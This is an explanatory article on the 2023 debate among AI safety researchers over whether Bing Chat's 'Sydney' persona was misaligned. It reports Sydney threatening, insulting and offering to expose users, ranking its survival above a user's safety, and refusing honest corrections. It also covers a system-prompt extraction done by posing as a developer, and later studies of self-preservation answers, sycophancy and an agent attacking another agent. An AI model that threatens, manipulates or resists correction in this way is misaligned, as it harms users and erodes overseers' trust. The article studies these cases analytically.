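# The dispute among AI safety researchers over whether Bing's Sydney was misaligned

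## What did Bing Chat do in February 2023?

In February 2023, the chat mode of Microsoft's Bing search engine made news for conversations in which it threatened users, insulted them and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. It called itself Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for it. Microsoft had built it on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, soon began to argue over whether Sydney was "misaligned", which loosely means that a system behaves in ways its makers did not want. Nearly everyone could agree that Sydney did that, but they disagreed about the cause and how worrying that cause was.

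Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February. Microsoft (2023) described it as web search with added AI that summarised search results, answered questions in a chat window and wrote poems, jokes and letters on request. The first embarrassment, a few days before the threats, was over factual errors. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, relayed Dmitri Brereton's finding that, in the launch demonstration, the chatbot had made up many of the figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts.

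### How such a chatbot is made

A chatbot like Bing Chat starts as a program that predicts text. Engineers take a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights, and run an enormous amount of text through it, much of it from the internet. At each point, the network estimates the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program picks a token according to its estimates, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. A network at this stage, called a base model, will continue any kind of text, including a physics lecture, a forum quarrel or a story about a murderous computer.

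To turn the network into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further to imitate example dialogues where an assistant replies as they would like. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's own replies, and further training shifts its weights towards the kind of reply they rate highly. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* likened this to teaching a dog with treats and scoldings. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which only gives the model examples to copy, RLHF also lets raters mark down an insult the model tends to produce.

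Two more ingredients change the model's input but not its weights. The first is the system prompt, a block of hidden instructions placed before the user's first message that gives the model its name and describes how it should behave. The model treats the prompt as more text to continue, so the instructions influence its replies but don't guarantee compliance. Sean McGregor (2023) demonstrated this with ChatGPT in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*. He told it never to reply with the phrase "two bits", typed "Shave and a haircut...", and got "two bits" back. The second ingredient is retrieval, in which software runs a web search and adds the results to the model's input before it replies. Bing had retrieval, which ChatGPT lacked at that time, so a tweet about Bing could become part of Bing's input a few days later.

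In February 2023, outsiders did not know which of these steps Microsoft had carried out or how thoroughly, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

### The conversations

Within days of the launch, testers got the chatbot to print what looked like its system prompt. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did this by posing as an OpenAI developer and posted the result on Twitter around 9 February. One rule in the text forbade the chatbot from disclosing the name Sydney.

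The first of the famous quarrels, which was unrelated to the leak, began on 12 February, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. According to Willison's record of the exchange, the chatbot answered that the film had not been released yet because it was due out in December 2022, but it also correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot said that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It then told the user "You are wasting my time and yours", and later "You have not been a good user", with smiley faces throughout. It finished by offering three options, the first of which was for the user to admit the error and apologise, and Bing's interface supplied a button for doing so.

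Curious_Evolver asked for cinema times and then politely insisted on the correct date. The user persisted longer than someone who only wanted a ticket would have, and eventually asked the chatbot why it sounded aggressive, which can escalate a quarrel. But the chatbot had already complained that its time was being wasted. Of the well-known conversations, this is the clearest case of hostility that the user had not tried to elicit. Another Reddit user, yaosio, also got a strange response without seeking one, after asking whether the chatbot remembered their last session. It said yes, produced an empty box and began to plead for help with its memory. It said it was "sad and scared" only after yaosio asked how the loss made it feel.

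On 14 February, after joking with friends about what AI systems probably thought of them, von Hagen gave the chatbot his name and asked for its honest opinion of him. He also asked whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and "Bing Chat", and found his tweets about the leaked rules. In the reply Willison printed, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety", ranked its rules above not harming him, and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

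He had provoked this by extracting the chatbot's rules and then asking it to rank them against his safety. The word "harm" came from his question, but the chatbot added the accusation of hacking and the warning that it would report him to the authorities. TIME quoted a milder reply, in which the chatbot said it did not want to harm him or be harmed by him, so he presumably asked more than once and got different answers. The harsher reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting the leaked rules allow only at the start of a conversation. If the chatbot was following that rule, it made the threat in its first reply.

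NDTV reported a later exchange in which von Hagen told the chatbot it was bluffing, and it answered that it could expose his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* described another exchange, in which von Hagen was by then plainly testing the chatbot, and it wrote that it would probably put its own survival before his.

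On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with the chatbot for two hours. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, admits that he pushed it "out of its comfort zone". He first asked about its name, code name and rules, which were already public. It declined to show him the rules and wrote that it felt good about them. He then explained Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the psyche that people hide, and asked about the chatbot's own. It answered that it did not know whether it had one. He urged it to try, and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot reminded him that this was an experiment and "not the real me", and then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

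Roose then asked what destructive acts might satisfy such a self. The chatbot wrote a list, but a stock error message replaced it. When he rephrased the question as a hypothetical, the chatbot gave him a list.

About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot declared its love for Roose. He wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted in *AI #1* that Roose had just confirmed he was the chatbot's friend and asked it for a secret it had never told anyone. A confession of love is a fairly ordinary way for such a scene to continue, but the chatbot's persistence is harder to attribute to Roose. When he answered that he was happily married, it told him that he was not. He then changed the subject and asked for help buying a garden rake, and it gave him sensible advice before returning to love. McGregor argues that the hidden rules, the earlier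 messages and the statistics of human speech online can explain every reply in the log. Perhaps they can, but they would have explained the log just as well if the chatbot had dropped the subject when Roose did.

Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the chatbot told him that it could blackmail, hack and expose him, ending with "I can ruin you". The message then disappeared. He also posted a death threat from the chatbot on Twitter (sethlazar, 2023), which according to his caption was for "exposing its plans" to Roose. Less is known about what led to these threats than about the other incidents, because the posts do not show what Lazar typed beforehand. It is therefore unclear how far he led the chatbot to make them, though the reference to Roose suggests that they had been discussing Sydney's press coverage. Roose, who had also seen a message disappear, attributed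 it to a safety filter, which would mean that separate software removed the words after the model had written them, not that the chatbot was hiding evidence. Lazar himself was worried about people using such systems to manipulate others on a mass scale, not about a machine escaping human control.

In many of the other cases, the user had been steering the conversation. Mowshowitz judged that a journalist at The Verge had "clearly primed" the chatbot before it claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. The chatbot compared Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin after he asked it to explain itself. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, many of the testers had strange experiences.

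### The limits

On 15 February, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to respond in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February, in a second post under the same heading, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 turns per day, with each turn consisting of one user message and one reply. Willison observed that the chatbot now also refused to discuss itself.

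Four days later, Microsoft began to relax the caps. TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions* quoted the company's statement that the limits had been a response to "a handful of cases". Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported new limits of 6 turns a session and 60 a day, with a planned increase to 100 a day.

A five-turn cap would have ended Roose's conversation when he asked to see the rules, long before Jung came up, and it would have ended the argument over what year it was before the insults began. It would not have prevented the threat against von Hagen, if that really was an opening reply.

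### What outsiders had to go on

ChatGPT was ten weeks old when the new Bing appeared, and it had not behaved the same way. Users had found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot past its safety training, and the best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), could make ChatGPT produce violent or sexually explicit text. But those users were trying to get forbidden material. ChatGPT did not regularly argue with users about the date, and Willison noted that since November it had produced nothing like the range of weird screenshots that Bing had in a few days. Demand for striking screenshots cannot easily explain the difference, because people had been looking for them from ChatGPT too, and for much longer. Something about the two systems differed, but the comparison does not show whether it was the underlying model, the training, the system prompt or the web search.

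There was decent evidence that the conversations were real. Willison first thought the *Avatar* exchange looked like a prank, but he came to believe it because it matched so much of what other people were reporting. Lazar had a screen recording, and the New York Times published Roose's full transcript.

The published screenshots don't establish how typical these conversations were, because people share startling exchanges and rarely share ordinary ones. Suppose that fifty conversations went badly enough to share. That would be one in twenty if testers had held a thousand conversations and one in twenty thousand if they had held a million, but the public would have seen the same fifty screenshots. Microsoft had the total and did not publish it. It did disclose that 71% of its testers, who were spread over more than 169 countries, had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, and that only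 about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot became hostile to users. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the vast majority of chats were shorter and more focused than his, which is some reason to think that conversations like it were rare.

Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Once von Hagen's story was on the web, Bing could retrieve it, and Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, finally got the chatbot to respond as Sydney by asking it about von Hagen. Each published hostile exchange showed later users how to provoke another and added to the text about Bing's hostility that the chatbot could retrieve before answering.

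Outside researchers could not study the model with their usual methods because they did not have its weights. They could not look inside the network, rerun a conversation a thousand times with one word changed, or compare the model before and after each stage of training. They could only use the chat window, and on 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

People in AI safety drew three conclusions from this record. One was that Sydney was pursuing goals its developers did not want, and that its threats and declarations of love were means to them. Another was that Microsoft had released an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, without enough of the training that keeps a chatbot civil. The third was that the model was playing an unstable character, which the system prompt, the user's messages and the search results could each trigger.

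## Does a threatening sentence count as misalignment?

On 15 February 2023, the day before the New York Times ran Roose's column, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger posted *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publicly debate. The post consisted mostly of other people's screenshots. Mowshowitz went through ten of its examples, beginning with von Hagen's exchange and the quarrel about *Avatar*. In others, the chatbot told a user it did not care whether they were dead or alive, and called someone a rude liar and not a real person. It also claimed to remember a favourite user named Adam, and invented summaries of conversations with him that never happened.

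Hubinger added little commentary. He guessed at causes, including that larger models may be more prone to such behavior, but his main point was that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned the chatbot surprisingly badly, because many of its failures were new or worse compared with ChatGPT's. Commenters argued mostly about the word "misaligned" in his title.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, replied that it was probably a mistake to see misalignment in these examples. Language models tend to hallucinate, which means they produce fluent statements that are false. The figures Bing made up for Gap's accounts, for example, were no guide to the company's finances. Wentworth applied the same reasoning to what a model writes about itself. If it prints "I'm thinking about ways to kill you", the computation inside the network does not necessarily represent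 the user or ways of killing them. By the same reasoning, Bing's message to von Hagen, ranking its rules above his safety, does not show that it would harm him to protect those rules, or even that it has rules or any internal awareness of the ones its developers trained it to follow.

Wentworth concluded that printing such a sentence is not really misalignment, since printing it does not harm anyone in defence of a rule. He wrote that output would count if it actually caused harm, for example by leading someone to suicide. It would also count if it was optimised to cause harm, meaning that the model chose the words for their effect on the reader, even if the attempt failed. Output can meet either condition without the other. For example, a made-up drug dose could kill a patient even though the model did not choose it to cause harm, and a user could ignore a skilful piece of manipulation that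 was meant to harm them.

Wentworth also made the point using LessWrong's term "simulacrum levels", which measure how far a statement has moved from a plain description of the world. A real attempt to harm someone would be at the first level, and a convincing imitation of one would be at the second. He placed most of Bing's messages at the third, where the model seemed to be pretending to pretend, because they were theatrically villainous but did not even look like serious attempts to hurt anyone.

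Mowshowitz reprinted the comment with approval. He made the same distinction when discussing research on other models, writing that expressing a desire for power is very different from pursuing it.

Wentworth's objection is stronger against threats than against the rest of Hubinger's collection. A threat includes a prediction about what the speaker will do, and Wentworth is right that the prediction may be empty. But an insult doesn't depend on a prediction. When the chatbot told a user that the user had no value or worth, it insulted that person whether or not anything in the network corresponded to a low opinion of them. Few of the ten examples depend on a threat to harm someone. Most are insults, accusations and fabrications, and it matters much less whether the model "meant" those.

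### Two senses of "misaligned"

Another commenter instead defined a misaligned AI as one that does things its designers tried to prevent. Wentworth fully accepted that definition, but he did not think Hubinger appeared to have used it to choose the examples. Hubinger replied that he had, choosing cases where the model behaved in ways that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want.

The researchers had been using "misaligned" for two properties. In the first sense, a system is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers did not want, whatever the cause inside the model. Goal-directed misalignment is narrower and requires that the system choose its outputs because they bring about an outcome the developers did not want. A chatbot that swears at customers because its training data was full of swearing is misaligned in the first sense, but it need not have any goal. An example of goal-directed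 misalignment would be a chatbot that flattered customers so that they would oppose its replacement.

Separating the two senses of "misaligned" mostly resolves the dispute over the title. Hubinger's criterion did not require a plan to hurt anyone, and Wentworth never suggested that Microsoft was happy with the threats. Microsoft's admission that the tone was unintended is enough to call Sydney misaligned in the broader sense. But the title invited the narrower reading, because many LessWrong readers had spent years discussing machines that pursue the wrong goals and were unlikely to take "aggressively" as a description of poor fine-tuning.

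AI safety researchers had never agreed on what alignment means. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he used the word for intent alignment, meaning that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. Under this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it has misread its owner's wishes is still aligned. The definition is hard to apply to a system that may not be trying to do anything. Christiano called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want, which, read literally, would include objects with no aims, such as a kettle. One commenter under Hubinger's post argued instead that language models have no goals and so can be neither aligned nor misaligned, and that on this view calling one misaligned is like calling a laptop misaligned because somebody could be beaten to death with it.

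*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, gives a definition that falls somewhere between Hubinger's and Wentworth's. Under this definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the AI could in principle have predicted it, so it must be present in the system or its training. By contrast, an AI that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral has made a mistake, because it lacked the information that made the joke hurtful. Bing had the relevant information in the *Avatar* quarrel, namely the correct date and the user's polite corrections. Whether its hostility was misaligned by DeepMind's definition therefore depends mainly on whether insulting or frightening a user counts as harm, not on whether the model had a plan.

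Both senses were still in use three years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, describes misaligned systems as ones whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. It later quotes the threats that Lazar received, without naming Bing, and calls the chatbot misaligned in the sense that "it produced outputs no one intended". It adds that nobody knows whether such incidents foreshadow more harmful behaviour. A reader who applied the first definition to the second passage would conclude that the chatbot had wanted to blackmail someone, which is the misreading Wentworth was worried about.

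### Were the hostile examples a fair choice?

Hubinger and Wentworth kept arguing after they agreed on a definition. Wentworth still thought the post contained too many examples that were easy to misread. He argued that threats were heavily overrepresented if Hubinger simply wanted to show the chatbot doing things Microsoft did not want. In his view, the most common unwanted behaviour was probably inventing sources, so most of the examples should have shown something other than hostility.

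Hubinger replied that hostility towards customers was surely the most serious failure from Microsoft's point of view, and also a new one. ChatGPT invented sources too, but it was very hard to get it to threaten anybody. Wentworth disagreed about the seriousness. He expected Microsoft to worry most about being sued after someone believed a hallucination and lost money, whereas threats were bad publicity with no obvious effect on profits. Hubinger answered that worse failures can always be imagined, but this one was still bad and new. Another commenter asked why publicity and profits should be so separate for a product that had only just launched.

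Wentworth's inference from frequency works only if Hubinger's examples were meant as a sample of what usually went wrong. Hubinger was mainly interested in what had got worse since ChatGPT, so it made sense to pick failures that ChatGPT did not share. He did not present them as a measure of how often Bing was hostile.

Microsoft's conduct gives Hubinger some support on the question of seriousness. The company kept the new Bing open after the errors in its launch demonstration, but imposed the five-turn cap after the hostile conversations. Mowshowitz pointed out that the cap would be a real problem for people doing research, who would lose their context and have to start again. So Microsoft gave up some of the product's usefulness to stop the threats. This is only moderate evidence that the threats concerned it more than the errors, because it could cap turns quickly but had no equally quick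 remedy for hallucination.

### How much evidence is a threat?

The harder disagreement is about goal-directed misalignment, and specifically how much more likely a chatbot is to be planning to hurt someone if it writes that it wants to.

Adam Scholl, another commenter, thought Wentworth was probably right but too confident. He would have bet fairly strongly against Bing's threats reflecting any threatening intent, but he knew of no principled way to distinguish hallucination from planning, and his impression was that nobody else did either. He wrote that "hallucination" was not a well-defined concept, and he doubted that it marked out a real category. We call a statement a hallucination because it doesn't match the facts, whatever kind of computation produced it. Wentworth had written that a threat does not "at all imply" an intention, which is plainly true if "imply" means "prove". Scholl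 thought the claim went much too far if it meant that a threat is no evidence of intention at all.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar guess in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* He thought it more likely that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before than that it had developed goals of its own. He was disturbed that no one had a clear explanation of its behaviour, so everyone had to speculate.

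One commenter proposed telling Bing that reading the name of the lead actor in *Transformers* would make the user kill themselves, then provoking it by talking about prompt injection, in which someone slips in instructions that override the model's own. If the chatbot printed the name only after the provocation, that would suggest it was choosing words to do harm. Someone tried this in about five conversations. The chatbot became annoyed in most of them, sometimes angry, and ended the conversation, but it never gave the name. Another commenter objected that the test could not measure intent, because a model might print the name simply as a likely continuation of the text.

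This was at least the right kind of evidence, since it concerned what the chatbot did when it had a chance to cause harm, not how it described itself. But five attempts can't show much, because the same result could come from a model with no wish to harm anyone or from one that would have caused harm if given more chances.

Wentworth and a commenter called dsj argued over a hypothetical future model that writes "I'm thinking about ways to kill you". Wentworth said that people who are trying to kill him don't generally tell him so, so the model was probably not imitating a real killer. dsj replied that people who are not trying to kill you are far less likely to say it, and that what matters is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sentence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Wentworth answered that the comparison should be with the most likely alternative,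 such as an actor playing a villain. dsj pointed out that such an actor is one of the people who are not trying to kill you.

An example can clarify the disagreement, though its numbers are invented because nobody has measured these probabilities for Bing or any other chatbot. Suppose that before the model writes anything, there is a 0.001 chance that it really intends harm, a 0.05 chance that it is role-playing someone who does, and a 0.949 chance that it is doing neither. Suppose also that it would write the threatening sentence with probability 0.2 under real intent, 0.2 under role-play and 0.00001 otherwise. Bayes' rule updates each starting probability by multiplying it by the chance of the sentence under that explanation, then dividing by the sum of the three products, about 0.0102.

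| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the sentence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real intent | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 2.0% |
| Role-play | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 97.9% |
| Neither | 0.949 | 0.00001 | 0.0000095 | 0.1% |

dsj was comparing real intent with everything else. Without real intent, the chance of the sentence is about 0.01, because role-play makes up about 5% of those cases and produces the sentence a fifth of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 divided by 0.01, or about 20, and the probability of real intent rises from 0.1% to about 2%. dsj was right that this is strong evidence.

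Wentworth was comparing real intent with role-play. In this example, both produce the threatening sentence equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and role-play remains 50 times as probable as intent after the sentence appears. He was right that someone who reads the threat should still think the model is almost certainly playing a part.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Wentworth's remark that killers rarely announce themselves implies that 0.2 is too high a chance of a threat given real intent. If we reduce it to 0.002, the probability of intent after the threat is about 0.02%, which is lower than before it, so the threat becomes evidence *against* a plan. The break-even point is about 0.01. The frequency of role-play matters just as much. If role-play is as rare as real intent, at 0.001, and the original chances of a threat still hold, the threat raises the probability of intent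 to nearly 49%. That is closer to the situation with a stranger in the street, who seldom plays a character, than with a language model, which does so all the time. The comparison with a stranger may be why dsj found it so hard to believe that such a statement could be weak evidence.

So dsj and Wentworth may have agreed about how to handle evidence but disagreed about how often a system with harmful intent would reveal it, which the transcripts alone could not settle. Another commenter thought that knowing how Bing was trained would help. If Microsoft had trained the chatbot to resist manipulation and it had learned to resist honest corrections as well, its stubbornness would be a real fault in its learned goals. If it had only copied dialogues in which people refuse to be corrected, its words would be closer to quotation.

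### When role-play can act

dsj's main worry did not require the model to have any real intention. In the hypothetical, the future model could also send requests to other computers over the web. dsj agreed that it might not have been thinking about murder when it wrote the sentence. But once the sentence is there, the model goes on to produce whatever plausibly follows it. What plausibly follows a death threat might include web requests that help to carry it out. If a role-player is convincing enough, the person it is threatening may not care much about the difference.

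Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, gave a more concrete case. He expected developers to build language models into larger systems descended from SayCan, a Google research project in which a language model planned tasks for a robot. In such a system, the model writes a plan and breaks it into steps, and separate software turns those steps into movements. If the model writes "kill this person" as a step, the machine may do it. Miles admitted that a plot written in plain English ought to be easy to catch, for instance by having a second model read every plan. But he did not trust that check against more capable systems, and he noted that companies might skip it because it would roughly double the computing cost.

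Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from a position much closer to Wentworth's. They denied that an entity with its own agenda was behind Bing's statement to von Hagen that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In their view, the model was playing a character with an instinct for survival, a kind of character common in its training text. But they also wrote that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once role-play has real effects, through a user or through tools such as email. For example, a user whom a chatbot had tricked into sending money would get little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role.

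In the invented example, role-play stood at about 98% after the threat and real intent at about 2%. If every system with real intent would act on the threat, but only one role-player in ten would, role-play would still account for about five times as much of the danger as real intent, because it is so much more common.

Later experiments have put models in situations where their text does have effects. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents run by language models need energy to survive and can share it or attack one another for it. One agent reasoned that attacking might be its only way to survive, and sent the other agent an apology that ended "Initiating attack." In two-agent trials where energy was running out, OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of runs. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt described the situation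 as a game. The other five models never attacked under either prompt.

The percentages match five attacks in six runs and one in six, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Its direction is still interesting, because one might have expected a model that was merely playing a part to attack more freely after being told that it was a game. The experiment cannot settle whether GPT-4o "really" wanted to survive, but the attack would have had the same effect on the other agent either way.

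Wentworth may still have been right about Sydney. In February 2023 the chatbot could write messages and search the web. As far as anyone outside Microsoft knew, it could not hack Lazar or report von Hagen to the police, so it could carry out its threats only through the people who read them. Miles and dsj were mostly arguing about successors with more tools, and the disagreement about those models is over how reliably a model that writes a threat would carry it out.

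Blackmail is an exception because the threat itself is a large part of the offence. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an AI assistant has blackmailed someone. Under its instructions, the response must reach the victim and imply that their personal information will get out unless they comply. Only considering blackmail doesn't count, nor does simply passing the information to other people. Lazar's chatbot wrote that it could blackmail and expose him, but the words he made public contain no demand, so they might not qualify. Von Hagen's case is closer to blackmail because the chatbot said it would hold back only if he did, and later threatened to expose his personal information. A judge following those instructions could reasonably call that blackmail without deciding whether Sydney had been playing a role.

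## Is there evidence that Sydney was pursuing goals?

In his post, Hubinger offered one explanation that he called "the scary hypothesis". Microsoft had claimed that Bing Chat was more powerful than ChatGPT, which suggested that it ran on a newer, larger model. Hubinger worried that "agentic" failures, in which a system behaves as though it wants something, might be harder to remove from larger models. If so, Sydney's threats would be an early sign of a problem that gets worse as models grow, and more careful fine-tuning at Microsoft would have had only a limited effect.

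Some of the transcripts read as if Sydney was pursuing a goal. Its conditional threat to von Hagen makes sense as a way to scare him away from its rules, and it kept returning to its love for Roose after he changed the subject. Hubinger could also point to research in which larger models more often expressed a wish to survive. This is the best case that Sydney had goals its developers did not want, and much of it depends on that research.

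### The study behind the hypothesis

The research was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, including Hubinger. The team used language models to write large sets of test questions, then posed these to models from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The models had up to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and had been trained with between zero and 1,000 steps of RLHF. In the tests relevant here, the model chose between two answers, so a model with no preference would pick each about half the time.

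Some of the questions were about survival. The pseudonymous writer gwern, prominent in the LessWrong discussion, read the paper's chart as showing that models with 22 and 52 billion parameters chose the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time before any RLHF. Smaller models stayed close to 50%. More RLHF made models more inclined to avoid shutdown, according to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026).

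Other questions measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In one, a user called Alice introduces herself as a language researcher, gives her opinion of recent work in her field, and asks whether the assistant agrees. Without RLHF, the largest model repeated the user's view about 75% of the time, again by gwern's reading, and RLHF made little difference.

The study gave Hubinger some support. Larger models gave more of the worrying answers, and RLHF, a standard method for improving a model's behaviour, did not remove them. But Wentworth's objection to the threats also applies to these questionnaire answers, because a model that picks "I would rather not be shut down" has not done anything to stay switched on. The RLHF result also does little to explain Sydney. If Microsoft had given Sydney less RLHF than ChatGPT, as many suspected, then on this evidence ChatGPT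 should have been more likely than Sydney to object to being shut down. Only the finding about model size could then explain the difference between them.

Evan R. Murphy, who had spent a lot of time with the paper, pointed out another limit, which was that the researchers had tested models playing an "Assistant" character. Different prompting or fine-tuning might draw on a large model's abilities without producing that character or its stated wish to survive. Murphy accepted that Sydney probably was a character of this kind. Gwern replied that this was enough for the argument, because Microsoft had built Sydney as an assistant and companies would keep building assistants. This reply supports a prediction about how such products will behave, but it gives less support to the claim that the model itself had goals, since a larger model might simply play a frightened assistant more convincingly.

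nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, noticed that the paper made a second prediction about Sydney. If large models flatter their users, Sydney should have been a flatterer, and its "utter lack of sycophancy" was one of the most striking things about it.

gwern thought the evidence was ambiguous. A 75% rate leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and Sydney was reasonably polite until someone started an argument. The screenshots had also reached the public through social media, often with parts of the conversation missing, so gwern could not tell a Sydney that agreed with users half the time from one that agreed three quarters of the time. This is fair, but it counts equally against the self-preservation argument. gwern had suggested that a much larger model might choose survival in, say, 75% of cases, and that users would find this striking. If screenshots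 cannot separate 50% from 75% for flattery, they cannot do so for self-preservation either.

### Do larger models behave worse?

Later work has cast doubt on a simple relationship between sycophancy and model size. nostalgebraist ran one of the sycophancy tests on OpenAI's base models and reported the results in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and a newer base model 53.5%. Changing the end of the prompt to match Anthropic's format changed these figures by only a few percentage points. A researcher on the original study suspected that the two analyses had used different statistics, but nostalgebraist recalculated and got similar results. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, then ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%.

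These results make Sydney's rudeness less puzzling, because there was no particular reason to expect a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to show the flattery that Perez and colleagues found in Anthropic's models. They also weaken the scary hypothesis, because if Anthropic's trend in flattery did not carry over to OpenAI's models, its smaller trend in self-preservation may not have either.

Some other models do show the trend in flattery. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used the same tests on Google's PaLM models and found that sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. They also found that fine-tuned versions of PaLM that had previously rejected the sum 1 + 1 = 956446 tended to agree with it when a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor did. Sydney did almost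 the reverse when it held on to a wrong date against a user who had it right.

Wei and colleagues have more direct evidence on Hubinger's hypothesis, which was about how hard failures are to remove. They trained the models a little further on invented examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion of it. Afterward, the larger models they tested got the sums almost entirely right whatever the user believed, while the smallest began agreeing with every false sum. So this failure, at least, was easier to remove from larger models. But flattery is a simple behavior, and the results may not apply well to failures that involve planning.

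More recent evidence also suggests that RLHF was never the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Zehr, 2026) found that, in three families of models, supervised fine-tuning alone produced at least 92% of the sycophancy score measured after training on people's preferences. A chatbot trained without RLHF could therefore still flatter users, depending a good deal on the dialogues it had learned to imitate.

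For self-preservation, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful later comparison. The researchers tested models' recommendations rather than asking them whether they wanted to survive. They told a model that it was a deployed system, showed it test scores for a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to make the switch. Then they gave it the same scores and told it that it was the replacement. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model argued for keeping the old system in the first role and for replacing it in the second.

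Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases, but more capable models did not consistently do it more or less often. The rate was 76.9% for Mistral-Nemo, one of the weakest models, and 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat, the strongest on a test of scientific knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also near the top on that test, had a rate of 3.5%. The evidence within model families was also mixed. Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters showed less than half the bias of the version with 8 billion, but GPT-5-Mini showed more than the smaller GPT-5-Nano. It is debatable whether the test measures a wish to survive, since a barrister who argued for whichever client had hired her would also get a high score. Whatever the test measures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the most capable models in the study and had the lowest rate, which would be surprising if such behaviour were always harder to remove from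 larger models.

### Had Bing learned the wrong goal?

Jacob Pfau, the commenter who wanted to know how Bing had been trained, suggested goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training cases but leads to unwanted behaviour in new ones. His suggestion was more specific and did not depend on size.

Suppose Microsoft had trained the chatbot on conversations in which users told it false things to get it to break its rules, and had rewarded it for standing firm. The chatbot could have learned at least two lessons from those examples: to reject false claims from people trying to manipulate it, or to reject any claim that contradicts what it has already said. Both lessons lead to the same replies in training, so both would earn the same reward. They lead to different replies only when a user makes an honest correction, as Curious_Evolver did while trying to get cinema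 tickets. A chatbot that had learned the second lesson would treat him as an attacker.

Some of the record fits very well with the idea that Sydney might have learned to be wary of manipulation and applied that wariness too broadly. A LessWrong commenter who had used Bing only about four times found that it became defensive and suspicious over an innocent question about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Juan Cambeiro reported that it called him its enemy after he pointed out that it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

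But nobody outside Microsoft knew whether the company had trained the chatbot this way. When another commenter stated as fact that it had been deliberately trained to be a bit aggressive towards suspected attackers, gwern asked how anyone could know. The system prompt's instructions about resisting manipulation might instead have made the chatbot prickly without any special training.

Pfau's more mundane alternative was that the chatbot had copied stubborn humans. A model trained on millions of online arguments can continue one without having the goal of winning it. Both explanations predict the argument about *Avatar*, so it doesn't favor either one. Microsoft could have learned much more by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the refusal to accept corrections had appeared only after training against manipulation, Pfau's first explanation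 would be much more plausible.

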